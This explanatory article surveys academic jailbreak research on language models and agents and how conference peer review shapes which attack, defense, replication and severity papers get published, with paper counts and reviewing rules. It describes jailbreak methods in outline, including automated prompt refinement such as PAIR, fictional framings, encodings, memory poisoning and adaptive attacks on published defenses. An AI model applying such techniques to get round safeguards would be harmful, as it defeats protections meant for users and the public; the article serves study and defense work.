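# How Peer Review Shapes Which Jailbreak Research Gets Published

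## What is jailbreak research, and how does it get published?

Jailbreak research studies inputs that make an AI model give help its developers trained it to refuse. The field developed around large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and has since extended to agents, which are LLMs that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Researchers report their results in preprints and at academic conferences. At conferences, other researchers review each submission and a smaller group decides what to accept. Because acceptance matters to academic careers, those decisions may influence which projects people start as well as which papers appear.

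### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use of a model, such as refusal training or a filter that screens the user's input or the model's output.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), a study of how useful jailbroken answers are, researchers first made models refuse ordinary maths questions. Suppose a user asks such a model for 17 times 23 and it refuses. The user then wraps the same question in other text, and the model replies "391". The rewritten request is a jailbreak. This example is harmless, but a dangerous case has the same parts: a forbidden topic, a model that normally declines, and an altered request that the model answers.

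The response must also answer the forbidden question. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early academic paper on the subject, sorts outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses to the original request, and unclear cases where the model misunderstood or went off topic. A paragraph on the history of multiplication, for example, would be classed as unclear.

The judge is the person, keyword rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the crudest kind of judge, a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any response that contains none of them counts as a jailbreak, so the paragraph on the history of multiplication would count as a success. In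 *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of the field, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) found five methods of judging in use: human raters, keyword rules, other LLMs, an automated text-scoring service called Perspective API, and custom measures. Two papers can therefore report ASRs for the same attack that measure rather different things.

Attacks also differ in the access they assume, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and see the output text, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to its words. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can inspect its internal states.

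Researchers usually justify publishing jailbreaks by treating refusal as a security feature. Refusal training often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the refusal is what keeps users from getting it. Because the model already turns down ordinary harmful requests, someone has to try to get past the refusal to test how well it holds. Attacking a system to find weaknesses so that they can be fixed is called red-teaming. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) justify their own attack as a way to understand weaknesses and prevent misuse. Such research is called dual use because a working attack is just as useful to someone who wants the forbidden answer.

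### Five kinds of paper

The most familiar kind of jailbreak paper presents a new attack. For example, Chao and colleagues present PAIR, an automated method that writes and refines jailbreak prompts with only black-box access to the model. Such papers typically describe a technique and report its attack success rate (ASR) against several models. Some reveal a previously undocumented weakness, while others present an attack variant, a new version of a known kind of attack, such as another fictional scenario or encoding.

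A defense paper proposes a safeguard and measures how much it lowers the success of existing attacks. Ideally, it also measures how much the safeguard increases wrongly refused requests or slows responses. *Addition by Subtraction*, from November 2026, is a recent example.

Replications repeat a published experiment, with the same method or a modified one, to see whether the result holds. A replication of PAIR might run the original code on the original models, or keep the attack and change the judge.

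Tests that break a published defense are easy to confuse with new attacks and replications. In these tests, a researcher takes a safeguard reported to be effective and designs an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defense. The technique may be old, but the paper contributes the finding that the safeguard fails against an attacker who has read about it.

Severity analysis examines how much real harm a successful jailbreak could enable, rather than how often jailbreaks succeed. *The Jailbreak Tax* is an example. It uses maths questions because they have right answers, which let the researchers check whether a jailbroken model still gave good ones. A high attack success rate matters less if the resulting answers are poor.

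Many papers fit more than one of these categories. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) presents both an attack and a defense. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which other researchers can measure attacks and defenses for agents. Anyone counting papers by category has to decide how to classify cases like these.

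### One paper's route through review

*AgentHarm* was submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three best-known machine-learning conferences, along with NeurIPS and ICML. Submissions were due on 1 October 2024, and reviewing was scheduled to start on 14 October. The authors posted the paper on 11 October as a preprint, a public version that has not been through review, so anyone could read and cite it before reviewing was due to begin.

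This is normal practice. Review at these conferences is double-blind, which means that authors and reviewers are not told each other's names, but posting a preprint with names on it does not break the rule. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) tells reviewers not to look for such preprints.

Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organizers then assign the papers. NeurIPS reviewers write an assessment, ask the authors questions, and score the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, with a separate overall score from 1 to 6. The workload is large, with ICLR (2026) reporting 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, a little over four each.

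Authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal. In the *AgentHarm* cycle, reviews were due to reach authors on 12 November 2024, with discussion to follow until 26 November. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper during the discussion. NeurIPS does not, and it limits each response to 10,000 characters; the response may contain new results, but reviewers are still supposed to judge the original submission. ICML sets three short rounds: a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer, and a follow-up from the author. The rules on revision could matter quite a lot for a jailbreak paper, because if a reviewer asks for tests on another model or with a better judge, ICLR authors can add the results to the paper, whereas NeurIPS authors can only mention them in a reply.

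The area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads all of this and recommends a decision, which the scores alone do not determine. ICLR expects area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". In 2026 NeurIPS also began asking them to give a first verdict before the rebuttal and to list only the concerns that could change the outcome. Authors may ignore the rest, such as a complaint about novelty relative to a method the area chair considers largely unrelated. So one area chair's early view can decide whether a new attack is too similar to an old one.

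ICLR had an unplanned trial of this arrangement in its 2026 cycle. Somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers froze the discussion, reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have gone. ICLR later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years.

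ICLR accepted *AgentHarm* for its 2025 conference, and the authors posted a revised version the following April. For its 2026 conference, ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, which it reports as an acceptance rate of 27.4%. The submission total includes papers that authors withdrew or that organizers rejected without a full decision. Among the 13,763 papers that received a full decision, the rate was about 39%.

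Acceptance gives authors a place in the proceedings, a presentation slot, and a line on the CV that hiring and promotion committees recognize. It can also bring formal privileges. Under the ICLR rules for 2027, people may submit only one paper if neither they nor their co-authors have ever had a paper accepted at a major machine-learning venue. A past acceptance lifts that cap and qualifies its author to review, so researchers with accepted papers go on to judge the next round. The qualifying venues cover machine learning, language, vision and robotics, but include none of the main security conferences.

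Some papers take longer to publish than *AgentHarm*. Chao and colleagues posted PAIR in October 2023, presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year, and revised it in July 2024. A workshop is a smaller meeting whose papers can usually still be submitted elsewhere. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later jailbreak paper, cites the final version of PAIR as published at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It also lists SmoothLLM, a defense, as published in 2025, though other researchers had already cited it as a 2023 paper. Researchers may have been using a result for a year or more by the time a venue decides whether to accept it.

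### Machine-learning venues and security venues

The machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML review jailbreak papers alongside work on every other part of the field. The main security conferences, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS, review them alongside papers on malware, hardware and cryptography. Their procedures reflect the decades that security researchers have spent publishing attacks on other people's systems.

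Under the 2027 call for papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must disclose it by the rebuttal deadline unless the chairs agree otherwise. Reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection. Authors who experiment on other people's live systems should explain how they limited the harm. Papers are either accepted or rejected, and a rejected paper cannot be resubmitted to S&P until a year after its original submission. Each accepted paper appears with a short public "meta-review" that gives the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns.

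USENIX Security has run two submission cycles a year since 2025. It rejects weak papers early and gives authors time to revise within the cycle. After acceptance, authors can submit their code and data for a separate USENIX evaluation. An earlier call for papers explicitly invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results.

ML venues are more open about reviewing. Most use OpenReview, a website that handles submissions, reviews and discussion and can make them public. ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, and for rejected papers if their authors opt in. S&P publishes only the meta-reviews of accepted papers.

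Researchers whose work is not a new attack have two other options. One is Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year round and puts technical correctness ahead of a reviewer's sense of a paper's importance. TMLR papers can still reach a conference audience, since NeurIPS is presenting 64 of them at its December 2026 meeting. The other is the systematization of knowledge (SoK), a type of paper at security venues that organizes and assesses existing work. S&P holds SoKs to the same standard as other papers but accepts them for their treatment of earlier research, whether or not they contain new results. USENIX also expects an SoK to do more than summarize.

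### From forum prompts to agents

Red-teaming of language models came slightly before jailbreak research. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, from 2022, used one model to look for failures in another. After ChatGPT's release late that year, ordinary users began writing jailbreak prompts by hand, using hypothetical scenarios and similar techniques. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) recounts how people gathered these prompts from Twitter, Reddit and Discord and turned them into test sets. Much of the first academic research measured how well these prompts worked on different models.

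In July 2023 *Jailbroken* examined why safety training fails, and by that autumn researchers had automated the writing of attacks with methods such as PAIR. Mao and colleagues divide the work that followed into stages, beginning with attacks on text models, then attacks through images and audio, and then attacks on agents, which may also target the tools an agent uses or the information it stores.

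By 2026, agents had changed what researchers measure. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested existing defenses inside a common agent framework and found that a filter can make the final response safe while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remains compromised. A judge that reads only the final response would miss the compromise.

Agents have also made the definition less clear. In Mao and colleagues' example of an agent jailbreak, a user asks a shopping assistant for 20 apples, and an attacker's interference causes it to put 10 bananas in the cart. Mia and colleagues would not count that as a jailbreak, because it redirects a permitted task without getting past any safety policy. Their narrower usage seems more helpful here, since no safeguard was supposed to block an order for bananas. Because of this disagreement, though,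 two surveys of "jailbreak papers" may not cover the same set.

### Submission, acceptance and access

If the published literature leans toward new attacks, reviewers are only one possible cause. Researchers may submit mostly attack papers, perhaps because an attack is a manageable project that produces a clear numerical result. Finding out whether reviewers favor attacks requires comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, which is possible with ICLR's public record but not with S&P's.

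Developers also shape this research by deciding what outsiders can test. A company that offers its model only through a chat window or a programming interface rules out white-box attacks, and once it retires a version, nobody outside can repeat an experiment on it. Mia and colleagues tested two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other researchers can rerun those tests for years, though it is unclear how far the results apply to the much larger closed systems that most people use. A replication might therefore be missing because nobody attempted it, because reviewers rejected it, or because the developer withdrew the model.

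## How many jailbreak papers are there, and how many are attacks?

Nobody has a complete count of jailbreak papers. Several researchers have counted parts of the literature, and most found more attacks than defenses, but the ratio depends heavily on where they searched and which papers they included. These counts cover what people wrote, published or cited, so they cannot show on their own whether reviewers prefer attacks.

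### Counts of jailbreak papers

Mia and colleagues ran a recent search specifically for jailbreaks as part of their SoK on agents. They searched Google Scholar, arXiv, OpenReview and three publishers' libraries for work from 2022 to August 2026, and followed citations backward and forward from influential papers. The search found 271 attack candidates and 88 defense candidates, or 3.1 attacks per defense. After removing duplicates and off-topic work by hand, they kept 116 attacks and 63 defenses, or 1.8 attacks per defense.

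The screening removed 57% of the attack candidates but only 28% of the defense candidates. If most of the discarded attacks were near-copies of attacks already on the list, the ratio before screening, 3.1, better reflects how much people write about attacks, and the ratio after screening, 1.8, better reflects how many different attacks exist. If most were off topic, 1.8 is the better figure for both. The search terms may also have tilted the result a little toward attacks. Alongside "jailbreak attack" and "jailbreak defense", Mia and colleagues searched for terms such as "memory poisoning", which names an attack and might not appear in a paper on protecting an agent's memory.

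Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the relevant attack and defense papers cited in four earlier surveys of LLM security. The totals are 156 attacks and 86 defenses, again 1.8 attacks per defense. The surveys differ widely, which weakens this agreement. Two 2026 surveys about jailbreaks lean in opposite directions, with one citing 25 attacks and 31 defenses and the other citing 41 attacks and 8 defenses. The totals also count a paper more than once if more than one survey cites it. Still, surveys that are not about attacks can also cite more attacks than defenses. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites 37 attacks and 17 defenses.

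Mia and colleagues found 359 candidate papers, so the jailbreak literature probably numbers at least in the hundreds. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a 2026 audit of attack benchmarks, uses a larger collection of 932 papers, but they come from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities and also cover other attacks on LLMs, so they can't be used to calculate the share of jailbreak papers that are attacks.

### Safety papers at the machine-learning conferences

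Jailbreak research has grown alongside the rest of AI safety research. An LLM classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onward as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025, and 999 in 2026 from ICLR and ICML alone. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

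Some of this rise comes from the conferences getting bigger. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025 and about 45% more in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). If safety papers had kept their 2024 share, the three conferences would have accepted about 510 of them in 2025, so conference growth explains a bit more than a third of that year's increase. Most of the rest reflects a shift toward safety as a topic.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is the largest category, with 657 papers. Adversarial robustness has 298 (13% of the safety papers), red-teaming has 286 (12%) and safeguards have 199 (9%). The robustness category can include both attacks and defenses, so the ratio of attacks to defenses depends on how its papers are counted. If every red-teaming paper were an attack and every safeguards paper a defense, the ratio would be 1.4 without the robustness papers, 0.6 if they all counted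 as defenses, and 2.9 if they all counted as attacks. These figures clearly show that the topic has grown, but they are little help in estimating the balance between attacks and defenses. They also include work on attacks other than jailbreaks.

### Zhang's count of cited papers

Zhang's main dataset is the largest attempt to measure the balance directly, though it covers AI security in general. Zhang took 16 SoKs on AI security and privacy, mostly from security venues, and labeled the papers they cite. The topics include facial recognition, model theft, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). Only one of the 16 SoKs is about jailbreaks.

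Zhang counted a paper as an attack if its main contribution was to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defense if its main contribution was to prevent, detect, mitigate or certify against such exploitation. Zhang put surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant side in a third category and left them out of the analysis. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 1,162 papers, of which 644 were attacks and 518 were defenses, or 1.24 attacks per defense.

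These labels make the dataset less useful for deciding whether new attacks crowd out other kinds of research. A replication of an attack would fall under attacks because it evaluates a way of exploiting a weakness, and so would a paper that breaks a published defense. Severity analysis could fall under attacks or into the excluded category. The 644 attack papers may therefore include some of the checks that reviewers supposedly neglect. Mia and colleagues' totals and the conference categories have the same limitation. None of these counts lists replications separately.

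Zhang also had to make judgment calls, usually from a paper's title and the SoK's description of it, and reports no test of whether a second person would assign the same labels. For example, Zhang classes tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who sees them as privacy protection might call them defenses.

The choice of SoKs matters more. Zhang's appendix lists the counts for each SoK, so readers can check how much the overall ratio depends on any one of them. The appendix counts a paper once for each SoK that cites it, so the starting totals below are higher than Zhang's headline figures.

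| SoKs included | Attacks | Defenses | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of those two | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| Only the SoK on jailbreak guardrails | 35 | 58 | 0.60 |

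The SoK on black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses. The one on certified robustness, which covers methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a model's output, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. The overall ratio is close to even if one of these SoKs is left out, and nearly two to one if the other is. A SoK naturally cites the kind of work it is about, so the total partly reflects which topics people had chosen to systematize.

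Attacks still outnumber defenses under each of these exclusions. In the appendix, 12 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defenses (Zhang reports 11 in the text), and the median SoK cites 1.8 attacks per defense. A range of 1.1 to 1.9 attacks per defense seems a fairer summary of the dataset than 1.24. The SoK on jailbreak guardrails cites more defenses (58) than attacks (35), but it is weak evidence about jailbreak research as a whole because guardrails are a type of defense.

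Zhang reports a higher figure, an average of 2.15 attacks per defense, for a separate group of surveys that includes the four on LLMs. Averaging ratios exaggerates the lean toward attacks. A survey with five attacks per defense and another with five defenses per attack would average 2.6, even if together they cited equal numbers of attacks and defenses. The average also leaves out a survey on machine unlearning that cites 14 attacks and 68 defenses. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys that have both counts gives 641 attacks and 442 defenses, or 1.45 attacks per defense.

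Most of the imbalance in Zhang's main dataset also predates jailbreak research. Attacks pulled ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time it takes for new papers to appear in SoKs.

### Security venues and machine-learning venues

Zhang also sorted the papers by where they appeared. Security venues published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defenses, or 2.10 attacks per defense. AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defenses, or 1.12. All four main security conferences leaned toward attacks:

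| Conference | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS published slightly more defense papers than attack papers, which doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that machine-learning reviewers reward attacks. AI venues overall still published more attacks than defenses, partly because of computer-vision conferences such as CVPR, where Zhang found 4.64 attacks per defense.

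The single SoK on certified robustness could explain much of the difference, though. It supplies 29% of all the defense citations before duplicates are removed, and a good deal of certified robustness research probably appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Zhang has posted a spreadsheet listing each cited paper's venue, so somebody could repeat the comparison without that SoK.

A count that does not rely on citations gives some support to the finding about security venues. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) counted the papers on evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misreads it, that IEEE S&P and USENIX Security accepted in 2023. They found 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers. This is a small sample from a single year, and evasion research is older than jailbreak research and mostly concerns systems such as image classifiers. But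 the two fields are closely related, and Eykholt and colleagues worry that research on LLMs will follow the same pattern.

Less information is available about LLM papers at these venues. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examines 72 LLM papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. A little over half are about the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and the rest use LLMs for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The study groups the papers by topic, so it does not count attacks and defenses.

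### Robots, where the numbers are nearly equal

The one recent count that found similar numbers of attacks and defenses covers embodied agents, such as robots that use an LLM or a related model to plan and act. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 attack records and 61 defense records up to 15 August 2026. Their survey covers jailbreaks but also attacks on sensors, training data and robot software.

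The near-parity depends on how much related work Liu and colleagues included. They divide the records into core studies, which directly examine a model that helps control a robot, and two outer groups of related work. The core studies comprise 50 attacks and 36 defenses, or 1.4 attacks per defense. The overall totals are closer because one of the outer groups, which includes research on autonomous driving and other methods that could transfer to robots, contains 22 defenses and only 3 attacks. The balance has also shifted toward attacks recently, from 21 attacks and 27 defenses in 2025 to 30 attacks and 23 defenses in the first seven and a half months of 2026.

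Their breakdown by part of the system counts 15 attacks and 8 defenses involving user instructions, the usual route for a jailbreak, and 29 attacks and 46 defenses involving the interface where the model's output becomes an action. A monitor that stops a robot arm from making a dangerous movement can work whether the attacker used a jailbreak, a doctored image or poisoned training data. Since one defense can cover many attacks, a field with more attack papers than defense papers is not necessarily badly protected. A field can also have more defense papers and still be badly protected, if many of the proposed defenses are unusable. Zhang does not argue for equal numbers, and Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure researchers' attention rather than real-world risk.

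### Why these counts cannot show reviewer bias

Suppose a conference publishes 20 attack papers and 10 defense papers. That result is compatible with reviewers who treat both alike, reviewers who favor attacks, and reviewers who favor defenses:

| Attacks submitted | Defenses submitted | Attacks accepted | Defenses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| 80 | 80 | 20 (25%) | 10 (12.5%) |
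| 200 | 50 | 20 (10%) | 10 (20%) |

The ratio of published attacks to published defenses equals the ratio of submissions multiplied by the ratio of acceptance rates, and the published ratio alone is not enough to work out the other two. Zhang's figure of 2.10 for security venues, for example, is consistent with researchers submitting 2.1 attacks for every defense and reviewers having no preference. Zhang explains the imbalance partly by incentives in review, such as a lower bar for novelty in attack papers. This may well be right, but the counts do not test it.

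Counts of published papers can be misleading about which topics reviewers favor. In Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), *NDSS’25 Statistics*, machine learning, AI and LLM security is the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers. Pöpper, who co-chaired the program committee, writes for NDSS that the topic attracted the most submissions but did not have the highest acceptance rate. The conference accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions overall, or 16.1%. Its published breakdown by topic does not separate attacks from defenses.

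Citation counts also depend on which papers people choose to cite, and those choices may favor attacks. In Zhang's data, removing duplicates cut the attack total by 18% but the defense total by only 8%, which means that different SoKs cited the same attacks more often than the same defenses. Perhaps SoKs repeatedly cite well-known attacks as standard tests, while each cites defenses specific to its own subject. Zhang acknowledges that the dataset reflects how SoKs and surveys represent the field, rather than everything the field produces.

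Estimating submissions by counting preprints would also miss many of the rejections that matter most for this question. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of influential ICLR papers, matched 77% of 36,113 ICLR submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a search engine that indexes preprints. The unmatched submissions were mostly rejected papers whose authors never posted them as preprints.

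### Evidence on acceptance rates

The closest available evidence on acceptance by type of paper comes from ICLR 2020. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) grouped all 2,558 submissions by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords, and calculated each group's acceptance rate. Among 99 groups, the one on black-box adversarial attacks had the highest rate, 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the whole conference. The submissions predate ChatGPT's release by about three years, so they concern earlier kinds of attack.

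This apparent strong preference for attacks could be luck. Wang and colleagues do not give the size of the group, but a rate of 53.33% implies a multiple of 15, so ICLR may have accepted 8 of only 15 papers. If each paper had an ordinary 26.5% chance, a group of 15 would do at least that well about one time in 40, and two or three of the 99 groups would be expected to do so by chance. This calculation is rough, since the groups varied in size and some contained others. If ICLR accepted 16 of 30 papers, chance would be a much less plausible explanation.

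Grouping papers by their wording may also put attacks and defenses in the same group, because a defense against black-box attacks uses much of the same vocabulary as the attacks. Wang and colleagues give no separate rate for defenses.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard than attacks, citing two defense papers that ICLR rejected in the same year. A reviewer of one paper thought the defense was a clever form of gradient masking, which makes weaknesses harder to find without removing them. A reviewer of the other asked for tests against adaptive attacks. Its authors replied that they had already run some and asked how to design a better one, but got no answer. These cases illustrate how a stricter standard could be applied, but two examples can't establish how often that happens. Eykholt and colleagues also take no position on whether the defenses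 worked, so the reviewers may have been right to reject them.

A better test is possible with existing data. The ICLR dataset behind *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* covers 2017 to 2025 and includes abstracts, reviewers' scores and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. Somebody could label each jailbreak paper in it as a new attack, a defense, a replication, a test of a published defense or a severity analysis, and compare the acceptance rates. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The results would apply only to ICLR. A similar study isn't possible for the security conferences, where Zhang found the strongest lean toward attacks, because they do not release rejected papers.

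Small numbers would limit what such a study could find, especially for replications. If ICLR had received ten jailbreak replications and accepted three, the underlying acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, also found that the number of reviewed ICLR papers grew eightfold from 2023 to 2027 and that first-round ratings became less useful for telling papers apart. More papers now sit near the cutoff, where ordinary disagreement between reviewers decides the outcome. Under those conditions, a mild preference for new attacks could change more decisions but would also be harder to distinguish from noise.

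If attack papers were accepted more often than defense papers, the cause could be reviewer bias, or the attack papers might simply be better. Comparing attacks and defenses with similar review scores could help control for quality, but it would hide any bias that had already affected the scores. Having independent experts rate the papers again might help, although they could share the original reviewers' tastes. Equal acceptance rates would not rule out bias either. If researchers expect reviewers to reject replications, most will not write them, and those who do may submit only unusually strong ones.

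The comparison also needs to include withdrawn papers. ICLR reports that authors withdrew 5,042 submissions in its 2026 cycle, about a quarter of the valid total. If replication authors were more likely to withdraw after poor first reviews, an acceptance rate based only on final decisions would overstate how favorably reviewers had treated replications.

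## What do conference review rules count as novel?

Acceptance figures do not show whether reviewers prefer new attacks, but conferences publish their reviewer instructions. In these instructions, the main machine-learning conferences are quite open to work that introduces no new method. However, some kinds of jailbreak paper are still easier to reject under the instructions than others, and reviewers do not always follow them.

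### Originality at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include significance and originality among their four criteria. A significant paper might give other people something to build on, handle a difficult task better than earlier work, or advance understanding "in a demonstrable way". An original paper might introduce a method, a task or a metric, or combine known techniques for a well-explained reason. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable".

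Suppose a researcher runs five published attacks on the same models and shows that four exploit the same weakness. The resulting paper could earn the top score for originality even though it contains no new attack. A paper that only reported the five success rates would less clearly offer any insight.

Reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 4, separately from the overall score. In the NeurIPS handbook, the descriptions of the overall scores put most weight on impact and sound evaluation. A 5 out of 6 (accept) is for a paper that matters greatly to at least one area of AI, or fairly strongly to several. A paper with "well-known results" is one example of an overall 1. None of the descriptions mentions originality, so a reviewer could give a careful check of old attacks a 4 for originality and still struggle to justify an overall 5.

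### The five contribution types

In 2026 NeurIPS began asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret its criteria according to the type.

| Type | Main contribution | How reviewers judge originality |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that fits no other type (most papers) | By the standard criteria |
| Theory | Analyses and proofs | A new proof technique, a synthesis of tools from other fields, or a new way to define a problem |
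| Use-Inspired | An approach designed around a specific real-world need | A new combination of known methods or a new framing can be enough |
| Concept & Feasibility | A very new idea, too broad to validate in one paper | High bar: the idea must change how people approach problems or methods |
| Negative Results | An understanding of why something fails or cannot be done | High bar: the result must contradict a popular belief |

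Nobody can change the type after submission, including the authors, so a researcher who chooses badly cannot fix the mistake in the rebuttal.

The Negative Results type matters most for people who check other people's work. NeurIPS requires authors to do more than report that an experiment failed. They must support the result with deeper analysis, such as a proof, or experiments that test a reasoned conjecture about the cause. The result must also surprise researchers and change how they approach an important question.

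The guidelines illustrate the last requirement, originality, with a linear classifier, a simple model that separates two categories with a straight line. It cannot separate categories whose true boundary is curved. An author can prove this very important result rigorously and explain it clearly, but it is not original because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it. A paper showing that one more safety-trained chatbot can be jailbroken would probably fail for the same reason.

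NeurIPS (2026) gives the 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* as a model of this type. Researchers at the time commonly thought that neural networks worked on new data for the same reasons as older kinds of model. The paper used specially constructed data and a theoretical analysis to show that those reasons could not explain why neural networks worked on new data. Few jailbreak papers will overturn such a widely held belief.

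For papers submitted under the General type, NeurIPS values insight into an existing method as much as a new method, but under Negative Results the insight also has to be surprising. NeurIPS tells authors to pick the type that fits best. A paper explaining why a published defense fails could plausibly fit either, and General looks like the safer option.

### The Evaluations and Datasets Track

NeurIPS also runs an Evaluations and Datasets Track with its own review form. Authors cannot submit the same paper to both tracks. NeurIPS (2026) divides the Evaluations and Datasets Track into eight contribution types, five for evaluations and three for datasets. One of the eight covers replication and audits of earlier evaluations.

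The instructions for this track are more explicit that a paper does not have to outperform anything: "Beating a baseline is not required" for a new benchmark or an analysis of an old one. For a paper on metrics, reviewers consider whether the metric would change the conclusions people draw from existing benchmarks, and a new framing can be original enough. User studies and red-teaming are another type of paper, where originality can come from a new way of evaluating how people interact with AI or from insight into the limits of human judgment.

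One NeurIPS example is close to jailbreak research. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports negative results about models in healthcare, so it could have counted as Use-Inspired or Negative Results. NeurIPS would place it in the separate track because it is mainly an experimental evaluation. By the same reasoning, a paper about how researchers measure jailbreaks would belong there, while a new attack or defense would normally go to the main track.

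### ICML, ICLR and ACL

ICML (2026) defines originality in almost the same words as NeurIPS, and also treats insight from existing methods as equal in value to a new method. It adds that soundness is separate from impact, so a paper can be fully sound "even if its contributions are modest or incremental". A careful replication should therefore not get a low soundness score for being incremental, but for an overall "weak accept" it should still advance at least one sub-area of AI and give others something they are likely to build on.

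The guide for ICLR's 2026 conference is less detailed and has no contribution types. Under ICLR (2025), reviewers judge whether a paper brings new knowledge and enough value to the community, and a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself a reason to reject. The guide also reprints two earlier reviews as good examples. In the more favorable one, the reviewer asks whether two theorems are new and names an earlier paper that seems to have proved one of them. This is a legitimate way to question novelty because the authors can look up the earlier paper and reply.

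The most detailed advice on novelty comes from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which focus on language technology. Its guidelines list 16 common objections that reviewers should think twice about, several of which could be used against a jailbreak replication:

- The results are not surprising. (A finding can seem obvious afterward even if nobody had tested it.)
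- The results are not novel. (The reviewer has to cite the earlier work, and reproductions "deserve a fair hearing".)
- The results do not beat the state of the art. (This is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution.)
- The results are negative. (Researchers need to know when something fails that they could reasonably expect to work.)

ACL Rolling Review lets authors select "Reproduction study" as a contribution type and, unlike NeurIPS, lets them choose more than one type. Its call for papers lists reports of successful or failed reproduction as a common kind of short paper, but authors must still explain why their result, positive or negative, is interesting and important.

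Reviewers there also score soundness and excitement separately. They must give reasons for a low soundness score, but an excitement score reflects personal taste and needs no reasons. This should stop a bored reviewer from inventing technical faults. But the overall recommendation combines soundness, excitement, novelty and impact, so a reviewer who finds replications dull can still give one a low recommendation.

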